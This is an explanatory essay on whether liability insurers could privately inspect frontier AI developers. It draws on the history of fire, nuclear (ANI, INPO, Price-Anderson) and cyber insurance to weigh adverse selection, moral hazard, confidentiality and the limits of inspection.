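# Insurers as confidential assessors of AI developers' safety

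## Why would an insurer inspect an AI developer?

Liability insurance pays for harm that the policyholder causes to others and is legally required to compensate. Drivers, surgeons and chemical companies all buy it. The insurer takes on the cost of its customer's mistakes, so it has a reason to find out beforehand how careful the customer is.

Several researchers and start-ups want to apply that reason to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These companies guard their methods from competitors, and outsiders who worry about safety see mostly what the companies choose to publish. The idea is that a developer unwilling to publish its methods might still show them to an insurer, which would keep them confidential and lose money if it misjudged them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues at length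 that insurers could make frontier AI safer, given the right laws. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that would profit if the idea caught on, though it did not pay for the paper.

### One policy, from application to claim

A company that stores solvents in tanks beside a river might want a year's cover against pollution claims. It would fill in a long application about what the tanks hold, how old they are, who checks them and what has leaked before. The insurer would then underwrite the application, which means deciding whether to insure the company, on what conditions and at what price. Underwriters of pollution cover don't always rely on the form alone. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, law professors writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe insurers that send engineers to see how a customer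 builds its landfill and disposes of its waste, and to tell it what to do better.

Suppose the underwriter estimates that the tanks have a 2% chance this year of a leak costing $30 million. The company pays the first $1 million of any leak, called the deductible, so it still loses money if the tanks leak. The insurer's expected loss is 2% of the remaining $29 million, or $580,000. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the national association of US insurance regulators, calls this part of the price the "pure premium". The insurer then adds expenses, taxes, a margin for surprises and some profit, which brings the premium, the amount the policyholder pays for the year, to perhaps $900,000.

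The contract also has a limit of $50 million, which is the most the insurer will pay, and a list of exclusions, which are kinds of loss the contract doesn't cover. Leaks the company already knew about are probably excluded. Trout writes that "Insurers will never replace the police," and nobody can buy insurance for deliberate harm, so anything the company pours into the river on purpose is probably excluded too.

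In March a tank splits, the solvent reaches a town's water supply, and the town sues. The insurer sends an adjuster to find out what happened, pays for the company's lawyers, and negotiates with the town's lawyers. If they settle for $30 million, the company pays $1 million and the insurer pays $29 million. If the bill is $80 million, the insurer pays its limit of $50 million and the company pays the other $30 million.

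The insurer has probably passed some of this risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Under excess-of-loss reinsurance, the insurer pays claims up to an agreed sum and the reinsurer pays the rest. If the agreed sum is $10 million, the reinsurer pays $19 million of the $29 million. The reinsurer relied on the underwriter who had seen the tanks, and may never have seen them itself.

If the adjuster finds that the company lied on its application about the age of the tanks, however, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers like this arrangement because checking only the few customers who later make a claim is cheaper than checking every applicant, and the threat still keeps most applicants honest. That seems fine for a burst pipe, but it is a poor substitute for inspecting beforehand when the risk is a disaster, since the lie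 comes out after the town has lost its water, and the town may then go unpaid as well.

### Why liability has to come first

So far we have assumed that the town could make the company pay. Under a negligence rule, it could only do that if the company had taken less than reasonable care. One well-known test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. By this test, the company was negligent if it left out a $400,000 lining that would have removed a 2% chance of a $30 million leak, because the expected harm was $600,000.

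Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The law often applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities. Workers' compensation in the United States is similar, in that the employer's insurer pays an injured worker without anyone having to establish who was at fault.

The choice between negligence and no-fault liability affects how an insurer spends its money. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its losses by making accidents rarer or by making fault harder to prove, which does not help victims. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that spending on lawyers is sometimes a less risky investment for insurers than spending on safety. This is partly why he favours no-fault liability for AI catastrophes.

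Insurance can do little when a developer faces no liability. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) made this point in response to a draft California report on frontier AI, which had expressed hope that insurance by itself might make companies bear the costs of their risks. A developer that never expects to pay for a kind of harm has no reason to insure against it. Forcing it to buy a policy doesn't help much either, because premiums follow what insurers expect to pay out, and that depends on the courts. If no court will make the developer pay, its liability insurer has no reason to inspect it, because there are no claims to prevent.

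### Two developers at one price

Suppose that liability is clear and two frontier developers each want $200 million of cover for a year. One has a 1% chance of causing a $200 million loss that year and the other has a 4% chance, so their expected losses are $2 million and $8 million.

If one AI developer is expected to generate $2 million a year in claims and another $8 million, an insurer that can't tell which is safer has to charge them the same price. To break even, it asks each for about $5 million plus costs. This is a bargain for the riskier developer, but the safer one is paying $5 million for cover worth about $2 million, so it leaves, either to go without cover or to find an insurer that believes it is safer. The first insurer now has one customer, who pays $5 million and costs $8 million in an average year. It can raise the price to $8 million to cover the claims, but then the safer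 developer will certainly stay away.

Riskier customers tend to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones, a problem economists call adverse selection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that George Akerlof shared for this work, describes the same problem in the used-car market, where sellers of bad cars crowd out everybody else.

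Inspection is therefore worth paying for. If the insurer could tell the two developers apart with an inspection costing $1 million a year, it could offer the safer one cover for $3 million, including the inspection, plus its usual costs. That is $2 million less than it would charge without inspecting. In this example, any reliable inspection that costs less than $3 million a year pays for itself.

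An insurer would learn little by waiting to see which developer has accidents, because the losses are so rare. The safer developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the riskier developer has a 66% chance. If an insurer began with even odds on which developer was which, and then saw one of them go ten years without an accident, its confidence that this was the safer one should rise from 50% to about 58%.

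An insurer can also identify risky customers without inspecting them, using a method that Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out. Knowledge Problem's *The Economist on Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* describes it for car insurance. The insurer offers an expensive policy with full cover and a cheaper one with a large deductible. Risky drivers expect to crash, so they choose full cover, and the insurer can tell them from safer drivers by the policy they pick.

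Suppose the riskier developer would pay up to $1.5 million above its expected loss for full cover. At the safer developer's rate, a dollar of cover costs one cent, which is three cents less than it is worth to the riskier developer. Buying $50 million of cover at that rate would therefore save the riskier developer $1.5 million, enough for it to give up the full policy. To prevent this, the cheap policy has to cover less than $50 million, which leaves the safer developer to bear more than $150 million of a $200 million loss itself. A gap in cover may be tolerable for a driver whose own car is damaged, but it is a bad result when the policy's main purpose is to compensate third parties after a disaster.

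Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, was once in the safer developer's position. In 1835, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, fire insurance rates were rising for every mill, whatever its own record or prospects. Allen had fitted his with a rotary fire pump, heavy slow-burning timbers, central heating in place of stoves among the machinery, and a fire wall around the room where fires most often began, but his insurer would not lower his premium. According to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, a short biography, he and some like-minded owners then founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It took only well-protected factories and inspected them periodically, at first by sending its own executives. Premiums and losses were both lower. Some of that must have been selection, since a mutual that admits only safe mills will have fewer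 fires even if its inspections prevent none.

Allen knew his mill was safer, but an AI developer may not know how safe its systems are. Ben-Shahar and Logue think the usual assumption about adverse selection, that customers know their own odds, is only half right, because customers know which precautions they have taken but insurers are often better at working out how much those precautions reduce the risk. With frontier AI, it may well be that neither side knows whether the odds are 1% or 4%. The inspector would then have to work out what the developer doesn't know as well as learn what it does, which is much harder than checking for a fire wall.

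### After the contract begins

An inspection before the sale doesn't prevent the customer from taking less care afterwards. Suppose the safer developer spends $1 million a year on extra monitoring, and its risk would double to 2% without it. If the developer is uninsured, it keeps the monitoring, because dropping it would add $2 million to its expected losses. With full insurance at a fixed price, it saves $1 million by dropping the monitoring, and the insurer bears the extra $2 million in expected losses. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

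Insurers guard against moral hazard by using deductibles, raising the premiums of customers who become careless, making cover conditional on particular safeguards, and returning to check. Baker and Siegelman (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Liability Insurance*, report that most studies find such contract terms work reasonably well, though their survey concerns liability insurance in general. All of these measures except deductibles depend on the insurer seeing what the customer is doing, so moral hazard is a reason to inspect repeatedly rather than once.

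Some companies take too little care even without insurance. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. For example, a developer with $500 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $100 million a year. But it can lose only its $500 million, so its own expected loss is $5 million a year, and a purely self-interested management would spend no more than that on prevention. It also wouldn't choose to buy $10 billion of cover, because most of the money would go to people it could not have paid anyway. This is why Trout thinks the law would have to compel the purchase, after which the premium would add the missing $95 million a year to the developer's costs.

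A rich developer can also avoid an outside inspector by setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies* reports that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one, and describes captives as essentially a form of self-insurance. Captives have ordinary uses, but a developer that shows its methods only to its own captive hasn't shown them to anyone outside the company, and it bears any losses the captive makes.

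### Lessons from fire insurance

Fire insurers faced many of these problems long ago, and *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, uses their history to argue for AI insurance (Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC). Benjamin Franklin and other Philadelphians set up a mutual insurer, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752. According to the company's *Surveying the Present*, its first surveyors were two master builders, and at least one of them had to inspect each house before the directors set a rate. Brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof were rated best. The company refused wooden houses after 1769 and was refusing houses with shade trees by 1781, so some owners founded a rival that accepted houses with trees, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*. A strict insurer can therefore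 lose customers to a laxer one, as well as to one that judges risk more accurately. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, grew out of a similar inspection. In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where builders were running miles of new electrical wiring through plaster and jute. They sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect it, and wrote the policies partly because of what he found. Insurers then helped to pay for the laboratory he founded in 1894. About half of the products it tested in the early decades failed, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). The laboratory sent favourable results to subscribing insurers and the full report to the manufacturer, so a secretive company could apparently keep a failure between itself and the laboratory.

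### What an insurer adds to an ordinary audit

An insurer has more money at stake in judging a developer correctly than a consultant or an auditor does, though either of them could also inspect an AI developer under a confidentiality agreement, even one that sells nothing. An insurer that passes a dangerous developer could owe up to $200 million on a $200 million policy, while an auditor that makes the same mistake keeps its fee and perhaps suffers some embarrassment or a lawsuit. The insurer can also act on what it saw, by refusing cover, charging more or insisting on a safeguard, without telling the public what it saw. Insurers of nuclear power plants, who inspect the reactors they cover, are probably the nearest working example.

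But the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. An insurer with a $200 million policy loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $200 million or $20 billion. It therefore has good reason to make such a disaster less likely, but no financial reason to reduce the damage beyond the limit. If it has passed most of the risk to reinsurers, it may bear only a small part of even the first $200 million.

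## How do nuclear insurers inspect reactors and keep the results private?

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but utilities couldn't buy enough insurance to ease their worries about the cost of an accident. Insurers had almost no accidents to learn from and only a few reactors to spread the risk across, and the worst case was bigger than anything they had covered before. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues report in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), written for Congress, that insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. Nuclear insurers supplied much of the report's material on insurance.

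In 1956 a group of insurers formed a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers jointly cover a risk that none would take alone. The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), began with a coverage limit of $60 million.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as they could reasonably buy and capped total liability for each accident. The government promised to pay for losses between the insurance and the cap.

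The system also channels liability to the operator. If a faulty valve released radiation, victims might ordinarily sue the valve's maker, the contractor who fitted it and the operator, so all three would need insurance against the same accident. Instead, the operator's nuclear policy covers anyone who may have contributed, except the US government, so victims claim on one policy and one insurer has a reason to inspect the site.

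In a severe accident, liability is in effect strict, because the operator and its insurer give up most of their legal defences. Victims only have to show that radioactive material from the plant harmed them, though the insurer can still dispute what caused an illness.

In the 1970s Congress added a second layer of cover, which has since replaced the government's promise to pay for accidents at large reactors. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the operators of all the large reactors pay the excess, whoever caused the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the reactors, gives the current sums in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

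| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | ANI | $500 million per site |
| Second | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the second | The same operators | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or about $750 million |
| Anything above | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The first three rows total just over $16 billion. In an accident that cost $5.5 billion, ANI would pay the first $500 million and the operators would split the remaining $5 billion, at about $53 million per reactor. An operator whose only reactor caused the accident would pay the same $53 million, or about 1% of the excess, as any other operator with one reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) confirms that the shares are equal for all reactors of 100 megawatts or more.

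Critics of the Act object to this. The economist Anthony Heyes wrote that the Act had largely taken liability for offsite damage away from individual operators. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that operators have no incentive at all to consider the cost of hazards particular to their own plant. That goes a little too far, because ANI charges more for some plants than for others. But ANI's layer is only about 3% of the $16 billion, and careful and careless operators pay the same for the rest.

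The equal shares give every operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, and the operators acted on it after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That accident is also the nearest thing the insurance has had to a full test. ANI had $140 million available. Its adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and asked them to return any unspent money, which brought back several thousand dollars. The pool also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, it had paid about $71 million, so the second layer of coverage was never used. The system worked as a way of compensating people, but its record on preventing accidents was weaker, since insurers had been covering reactors for two decades when this one melted.

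### How ANI inspects a plant

ANI manages the insurance but isn't an insurance company. In 2019 it had 23 member insurers, each taking a fixed share of the premiums and losses. ANI's engineers inspect on behalf of all of them, so an operator doesn't have to show its plant to 23 companies. The members kept 66% of the risk in 2019, up from 31% in 1998, which Arceneaux and colleagues attribute to large insurers growing more comfortable with it.

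According to *Engineering*, from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the department that carries out inspections includes engineers, people from nuclear operations, and health physicists, who specialise in protecting people from radiation. On *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW, ANI engineering director Seth Breitmaier explained how they work.

Nuclear insurers start their review before they issue a policy. Their engineers, underwriters and claims staff assess the proposed site and design together. Population density affects the premium, and American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) may refuse a site that fails its requirements. The engineers consider natural hazards and how the operator plans to deal with them. If the land has a nuclear or industrial past, ANI needs enough data to tell old contamination from new, because it will not pay for the old. This can take months.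 Valuable property nearby, such as a data centre, can raise the premium because an accident would cause more damage.

ANI typically insures a plant under construction for only $1 million. It often issues a policy before the operator has finished setting up its safety programmes, then follows their progress for years. Breitmaier describes readiness as the result of this long review, which no single inspection could replace.

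At a working plant, the engineers look at how the operator monitors groundwater and environmental releases, prevents fires, stores and ships radioactive waste, and prepares for emergencies. ANI also covers claims by contract workers for radiation injuries, so its engineers check how the plant measures workers' doses, controls contamination and trains people. According to *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, inspectors concentrate on programmes and management, which complements the regulator's work.

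Breitmaier says the inspections are meant to make claims less likely and to help defend against those that are made. The same precaution often does both. Years of groundwater records can warn the operator of a leak, and if a neighbour blames the plant for an illness, they can also show whether anything radioactive was moving towards his well. But an insurer that cared only about winning in court would want those records too, so some of what ANI asks for may help its legal defence more than it protects the neighbours.

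After an inspection, the engineers recommend ways to make losses rarer or smaller, according to *Engineering for Safety* by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) says that ANI shares its reports and recommendations with the operator. The public sees much less. The premiums in the NRC's backgrounder, for example, are averages (about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor), so they don't show how ANI rates any particular plant.

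### What a bad rating costs

ANI's underwriters rely mostly on judgement because there have been so few accidents. They consider a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history, of which size and location usually matter most. They compare each reactor's operating history with those of all the others they insure, and add a credit or a charge.

Inspection findings influence the price through the Engineering Rating Factor, which Trout describes as a way of adding surcharges to the base premium. Breitmaier says that a hazard the operator hasn't properly addressed can affect the factor, and may affect whether ANI will insure the site.

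The surcharge is too small to worry an operator much. If a poor rating added 20% to an average annual premium of $1.1 million, the operator would pay an extra $220,000 a year. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the year and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in about $315 million. ANI also puts about 75% of each liability premium into a reserve for losses and returns a portion after ten years. The refund depends mainly on the whole industry's losses, so an operator can do little to increase it by being careful on its own.

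The policy itself gives ANI a much stronger hold over operators, because they can't lawfully run a large reactor without cover and ANI is the only pool that writes it. At the prices above, a closed reactor forgoes about $860,000 a day, nearly four times what the surcharge costs in a year. Withdrawing cover is too drastic to threaten easily over a problem like untidy groundwater records, but the possibility must make ANI's recommendations difficult to ignore.

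### The operators' insurer and the operators' inspectors

ANI pays for harm to the public. Operators insure the plant itself through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual they own. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, so that operators could afford to clean up a damaged reactor. NEIL is the only company that provides it. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes the rating agency AM Best as saying that NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities.

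NEIL's members share one another's losses more directly than ANI's customers do. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project plant set a premium of $4.785 million for the year and allowed a further charge of ten times that, $47.85 million. NEIL also took on 27% of ANI's liability risk in 2019, so the operators own a company that loses money when any of them harms the public. In the other direction, American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes a pool that reinsures NEIL's property cover.

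NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Trout. The industry set up INPO after Three Mile Island to inspect its own plants. Jack Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC's inspectors, thinks the operators created INPO because they had realised that the second layer of insurance made them one another's insurers.

INPO describes its visits in its chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The World Association of Nuclear Operators runs larger peer reviews, which have historically used teams of 18 to 25 experts, and INPO makes its own visit two years after each one. The size of INPO's team depends on how well the plant is doing. Evaluators watch the operating crews deal with simulated emergencies, judge whether the staff notice and correct their own weaknesses, and give the plant an overall score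 from 1 to 5. INPO's managers also assess 13 areas of the plant's work and forecast how each will change over the next six months.

The utility's chief executive hears the results at a meeting at the end of the visit. The report is then distributed under a policy that INPO's board approves. INPO will also brief a utility's directors on how their plants are doing if the directors invite it. ANI's engineers look at INPO's work when it is available to them, for instance when judging whether a new operator is ready.

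The strongest link between INPO and insurance is the membership rule. A plant needs property insurance, only NEIL sells it, and NEIL requires INPO membership, so every operator has to let INPO's evaluators in, whatever score they give. A poor score may well raise a premium too, since ANI reads INPO's work.

The main reason for privacy is probably candour. INPO's teams often give the utility's chief executive comments that INPO calls subjective and intuitive, hoping the utility will deal with a problem before it affects the plant. An evaluator who suspects that managers have grown complacent can tell their boss in a private meeting. If the report were public, he would be much less likely to include that suspicion, since an opposing lawyer could quote it, and staff would be less likely to tell him the things that raised it.

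INPO's confidentiality has limits, which have been useful. It once took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and to the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs, according to Trout, who draws on a history of INPO by Joseph Rees. Because INPO normally kept its findings private, the threat of sharing them gave it strong leverage.

Inspection results are harder to keep private once a government agency has a copy. The NRC (2020) lists evaluations of the Browns Ferry plant from 1982 (52 pages) and the Hatch plant in Georgia from 1983 (39 pages) in its response to a freedom-of-information request. An AI developer that agreed to confidential inspections would want to know whether the inspector's files could reach an agency that must answer such requests.

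### Does the rating track safety?

John Gudgel looked for evidence that nuclear insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. His dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), covers nuclear power, pollution and cybersecurity in health care, and concludes that insurance can improve the safety of companies working with new technologies. His later article, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (2023), compares liability and property premiums with key measures of nuclear safety.

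Trout reports that in Gudgel's data, the Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with INPO's safety index. He doesn't give the strength of the correlation, or the number of plants and years behind it. His account therefore supports the claim that safer plants tend to get better ratings from ANI, but not any claim about how precise those ratings are.

Even a strong correlation would not show that ANI's own inspections contributed to its rating. If ANI's engineers never left the office, and just surcharged the plants that did badly in the NRC's reports, the rating would still match those reports perfectly. It would probably match INPO's private index too, because a badly run plant tends to do badly with both sets of inspectors.

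ANI's engineers visit plants, but ANI also draws on other organizations' assessments. Arceneaux and colleagues list regulatory performance among the factors in ANI's premiums, so some of the correlation between those premiums and the NRC's assessments is built in. Breitmaier says that ANI looks first at the NRC's work when it judges whether a new operator is ready. ANI also keeps in touch with the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating their work. This is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell how much ANI would know without them.

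A more informative test would look at the plants on which ANI and the NRC disagreed and check whose assessment better matched later problems. If plants that ANI had marked down went on to have more problems than the NRC's reports suggested, the insurer's inspections would be adding information. Another test would check whether operators fixed the problems for which they had paid a surcharge. A correlation at a single point in time can't settle either question. Trout's other evidence is that insurers once judged the frequency of serious accidents better than an official study had, but this concerns the average reactor and doesn't show that insurers can tell which plants are safer.

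US plants have become much safer and more reliable, at least by INPO's account, with fewer unplanned shutdowns and safety systems that are more often in working order. The NRC, INPO and the insurers were all inspecting the same plants during those years, so it is hard to say how much credit the insurers deserve, though they probably deserve some.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

In 2019 ANI insured 98 power reactors at 58 sites, few enough for a small staff to know well, and the reactors were similar enough to compare with one another. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so a small team could visit them all. But an insurer with half a dozen customers would have little to compare each one with, and it would have to work out what good practice is while checking for it.

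They also work alongside a public regulator. The NRC publishes a grade for every reactor and holds a public meeting or other event for each plant. In its 2026 results, five reactors were in the second-highest of five categories and none was lower. People who live near a reactor can therefore learn roughly how it is doing, even though ANI and INPO keep their findings private. ANI can also check its opinion against the NRC's. The United States has no agency that licenses and inspects frontier AI developers in this way, so an AI insurer would have to find out for itself much of what ANI can look up.

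Anyone licensed to run a reactor must have cover, whether or not they sell electricity. The Code of Federal Regulations sets smaller sums for some smaller reactors, such as $2.5 million for certain reactors of between one and ten megawatts. In 2019 ANI insured ten reactors that produced no commercial power, some of them at universities. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to insure an AI developer that sells nothing, because it shows that a law can require insurance for a dangerous activity regardless of sales. No such law makes frontier developers buy catastrophe cover today, though Trout and others have proposed one. Even the nuclear system has a gap, since ANI doesn't insure reactors that operate under the authority of the Departments of Energy or Defense, which have separate financial protection.

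ANI also has a near-monopoly, so a utility that dislikes its recommendations can't switch to a laxer insurer the way Philadelphia's tree-owners did. An AI developer could try another insurer, set up its own insurer (a captive) or go uninsured.

Reactor technology has also been stable. Arceneaux and colleagues wrote that after more than six decades, underwriters still faced the same basic risks as their predecessors. A reactor that ANI inspected last year is mostly the same machine this year. New reactor designs, with unfamiliar fuels and coolants, now present ANI with a problem closer to the one an AI insurer would face. About three years ago, ANI set up a special group to review them, and Breitmaier warns that unfamiliar technology and a small staff both slow the work. Developers of nuclear plants can allow for this by applying early, because a plant takes years to build. A frontier developer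 may replace its best model within months, so an insurer working at ANI's pace could finish its review after the model had been retired.

Nuclear operators also have less to fear from a leak than AI developers do. Their evaluations are private mostly because they are embarrassing. A rival that learned how a utility monitors its groundwater could not use that to take its customers, and INPO regularly borrows experts from one utility to review or assist another. A frontier AI developer would not want a competitor's engineers on the inspection team, since some of what they saw would be worth stealing. ANI and INPO have shown that inspectors can mostly keep a bad report private for decades, but they have had much less practice guarding secrets that an AI developer's competitors would pay for.

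## Why did cyber insurers learn so little about their customers' security?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking and computer failures, such as ransoms, interrupted business and lawsuits over stolen data. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited about 60 people, ten of them from insurers, to a workshop on what was holding the market back. The department hoped that a bigger market would improve security. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist, described how insurers could see claims from many companies, learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them (Department of Homeland Security, *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop*, 2012). Other participants pointed out that insurers had little data on most kinds of attack and no agreed standards for comparing companies.

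Fire insurance was the model for Thomas Finan, who led the department's work on cyber insurance. He hoped underwriters would find an equivalent of the sprinkler, which insurers could require because everybody knew it worked. In *The Role of Cyber Insurance in Risk Management* (2016), he told Congress that they might find one someday but hadn't yet. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that cyber insurance has done little to make companies more secure, and that AI insurance will probably do no better.

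### How underwriters judge a company's security

Underwriters at the department's 2012 to 2014 workshops told Finan that they usually asked an applicant 20 to 25 general questions, enough to turn away the worst-prepared companies. They no longer sent hundreds of detailed questions and rarely spent weeks testing an applicant's systems. Some cared more about what they called risk culture, including whether a company's leaders knew what attacks it and its competitors had suffered.

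Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers still rely mainly on questionnaires, though these now contain dozens of questions. Insurers ask whether a company encrypts its data, installs security updates regularly, and uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. An honest "yes" can still mislead the insurer. A company might turn on MFA for its current staff but forget an old administrator account, which a hacker could use to get in.

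Trout reports that insurers have also recently begun to scan their customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. A scan from outside can find an out-of-date server that anyone on the internet can reach, but it reveals much less about what an intruder could do once inside.

Most insurers also refuse to cover a company that lacks certain controls. The best known is MFA, and Trout also mentions endpoint detection, software that monitors individual computers for signs of an intruder.

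The price, however, depends mostly on a company's revenue and industry. Two retailers of the same size that both tick the required boxes will probably pay about the same, even if one employs five security engineers and the other none.

### A wrong answer about MFA

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover in March 2022. Hackers had broken into the company in December 2020 using an administrator's username and password. ICS told Travelers about that attack and said it had improved its security since. Its chief executive also signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrative access. Travelers issued the policy, for $1 million according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), and cover began in April.

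In May, ICS suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. It asked a federal court to void the policy (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). By the end of August, the two sides had agreed to treat the policy as if it had never existed, so ICS received no insurance payment for the attack (Insurance Journal, 2022). No court ruled on whether ICS had lied or misunderstood the question.

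Travelers could have found the problem in March by asking ICS to show an administrator logging in. It had reason to ask, since hackers had used a stolen administrator password 15 months earlier, and MFA is meant largely to stop hackers from using stolen passwords. But Travelers' right to cancel the policy already protected it if ICS's answer was false, though that right did nothing to protect ICS from the attack.

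In an earlier case, the insurer Columbia tried to void the policy of Cottage Health, a hospital operator. Columbia argued that it could do so over a careless mistake on the application, even if nobody had meant to deceive, according to Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements*. Under that argument, a company could pay premiums for years and still lose its coverage because someone in its IT department had misremembered a setting.

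### Why insurers didn't look harder

Schwarcz and Wolff blame several problems that made one another worse. Companies had to report thefts of personal data, but they could keep most other attacks quiet, and usually did, for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment. Insurers therefore had little to learn from until they had paid claims of their own. Finan heard a related complaint that insurers sold hardly any cover for cyberattacks on infrastructure because they had no claims data on them, and had no claims data because they hadn't sold the cover.

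The data also went out of date because hackers, unlike fires, look for weak points and change their methods when their targets improve. A jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Customers didn't want thorough inspections either. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes brokers and clients pressing insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insists on testing a company's network for two weeks can easily lose that company to a rival that requires only a short form.

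Inspection can pay for itself on a $200 million policy, but it is much harder to justify on a small one. Suppose a manufacturer pays $20,000 a year for $1 million of cover, and a proper test of its network costs $30,000. Even if the test proved that the company would never make a claim, the insurer couldn't cut the premium enough to offset the cost of the test.

Insurers also weren't sure which defences to look for. They could have learned this from their own claims, by checking which defences were working at each hacked company. Their records often leave out that information, largely because of lawyers.

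### Secrecy after a breach

When hackers break into a company, it usually hires forensic investigators to find out how they did it. An underwriter would want to read the investigators' report, but so would anyone suing the company for negligence, since what the company did wrong is most of what a plaintiff needs to prove.

US law lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyer from a legal opponent, and gives some protection to documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. After a breach, companies therefore have a lawyer hire and supervise the investigators, hoping these protections will cover the report. Courts have sometimes ruled that they don't. In 2020 a court made the bank Capital One hand over its investigators' report on a breach. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* recounts how the law firm Clark Hill lost a similar argument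 about its own breach.

Many lawyers responded by asking investigators to write less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer recalled getting written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% of the time since.

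The three researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is across an industry. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers, so the practices they heard about probably affect a large share of insured breaches.

Whether a breach gets a written report also depends partly on how good the company's security was. Several lawyers were less likely to ask for a report if the security had been terrible or a lawsuit was likely, and more likely to want one if hackers had beaten good defences. An insurer that collected every written report would therefore read mostly about well-defended victims, and might conclude that good defences don't help much.

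Insurers almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators. Instead, a lawyer answers their factual questions about the breach by phone. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs. One insurer compared the process to a game of telephone, because the investigators tell the company, the company tells its lawyer, and the lawyer tells the insurer.

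Insurers put up with this mainly because a frank report could help a plaintiff win damages that the insurer would have to pay. Underwriters told the researchers that they would like to see the reports, but claims staff were less interested. Some insurers worried that demanding reports would drive customers away, and one admitted that most insurers wouldn't know how to read them. The lawyers most likely to forbid a report were specialists who got much of their work from insurers' lists of approved firms, so insurers were helping to fund the lawyers who kept them uninformed.

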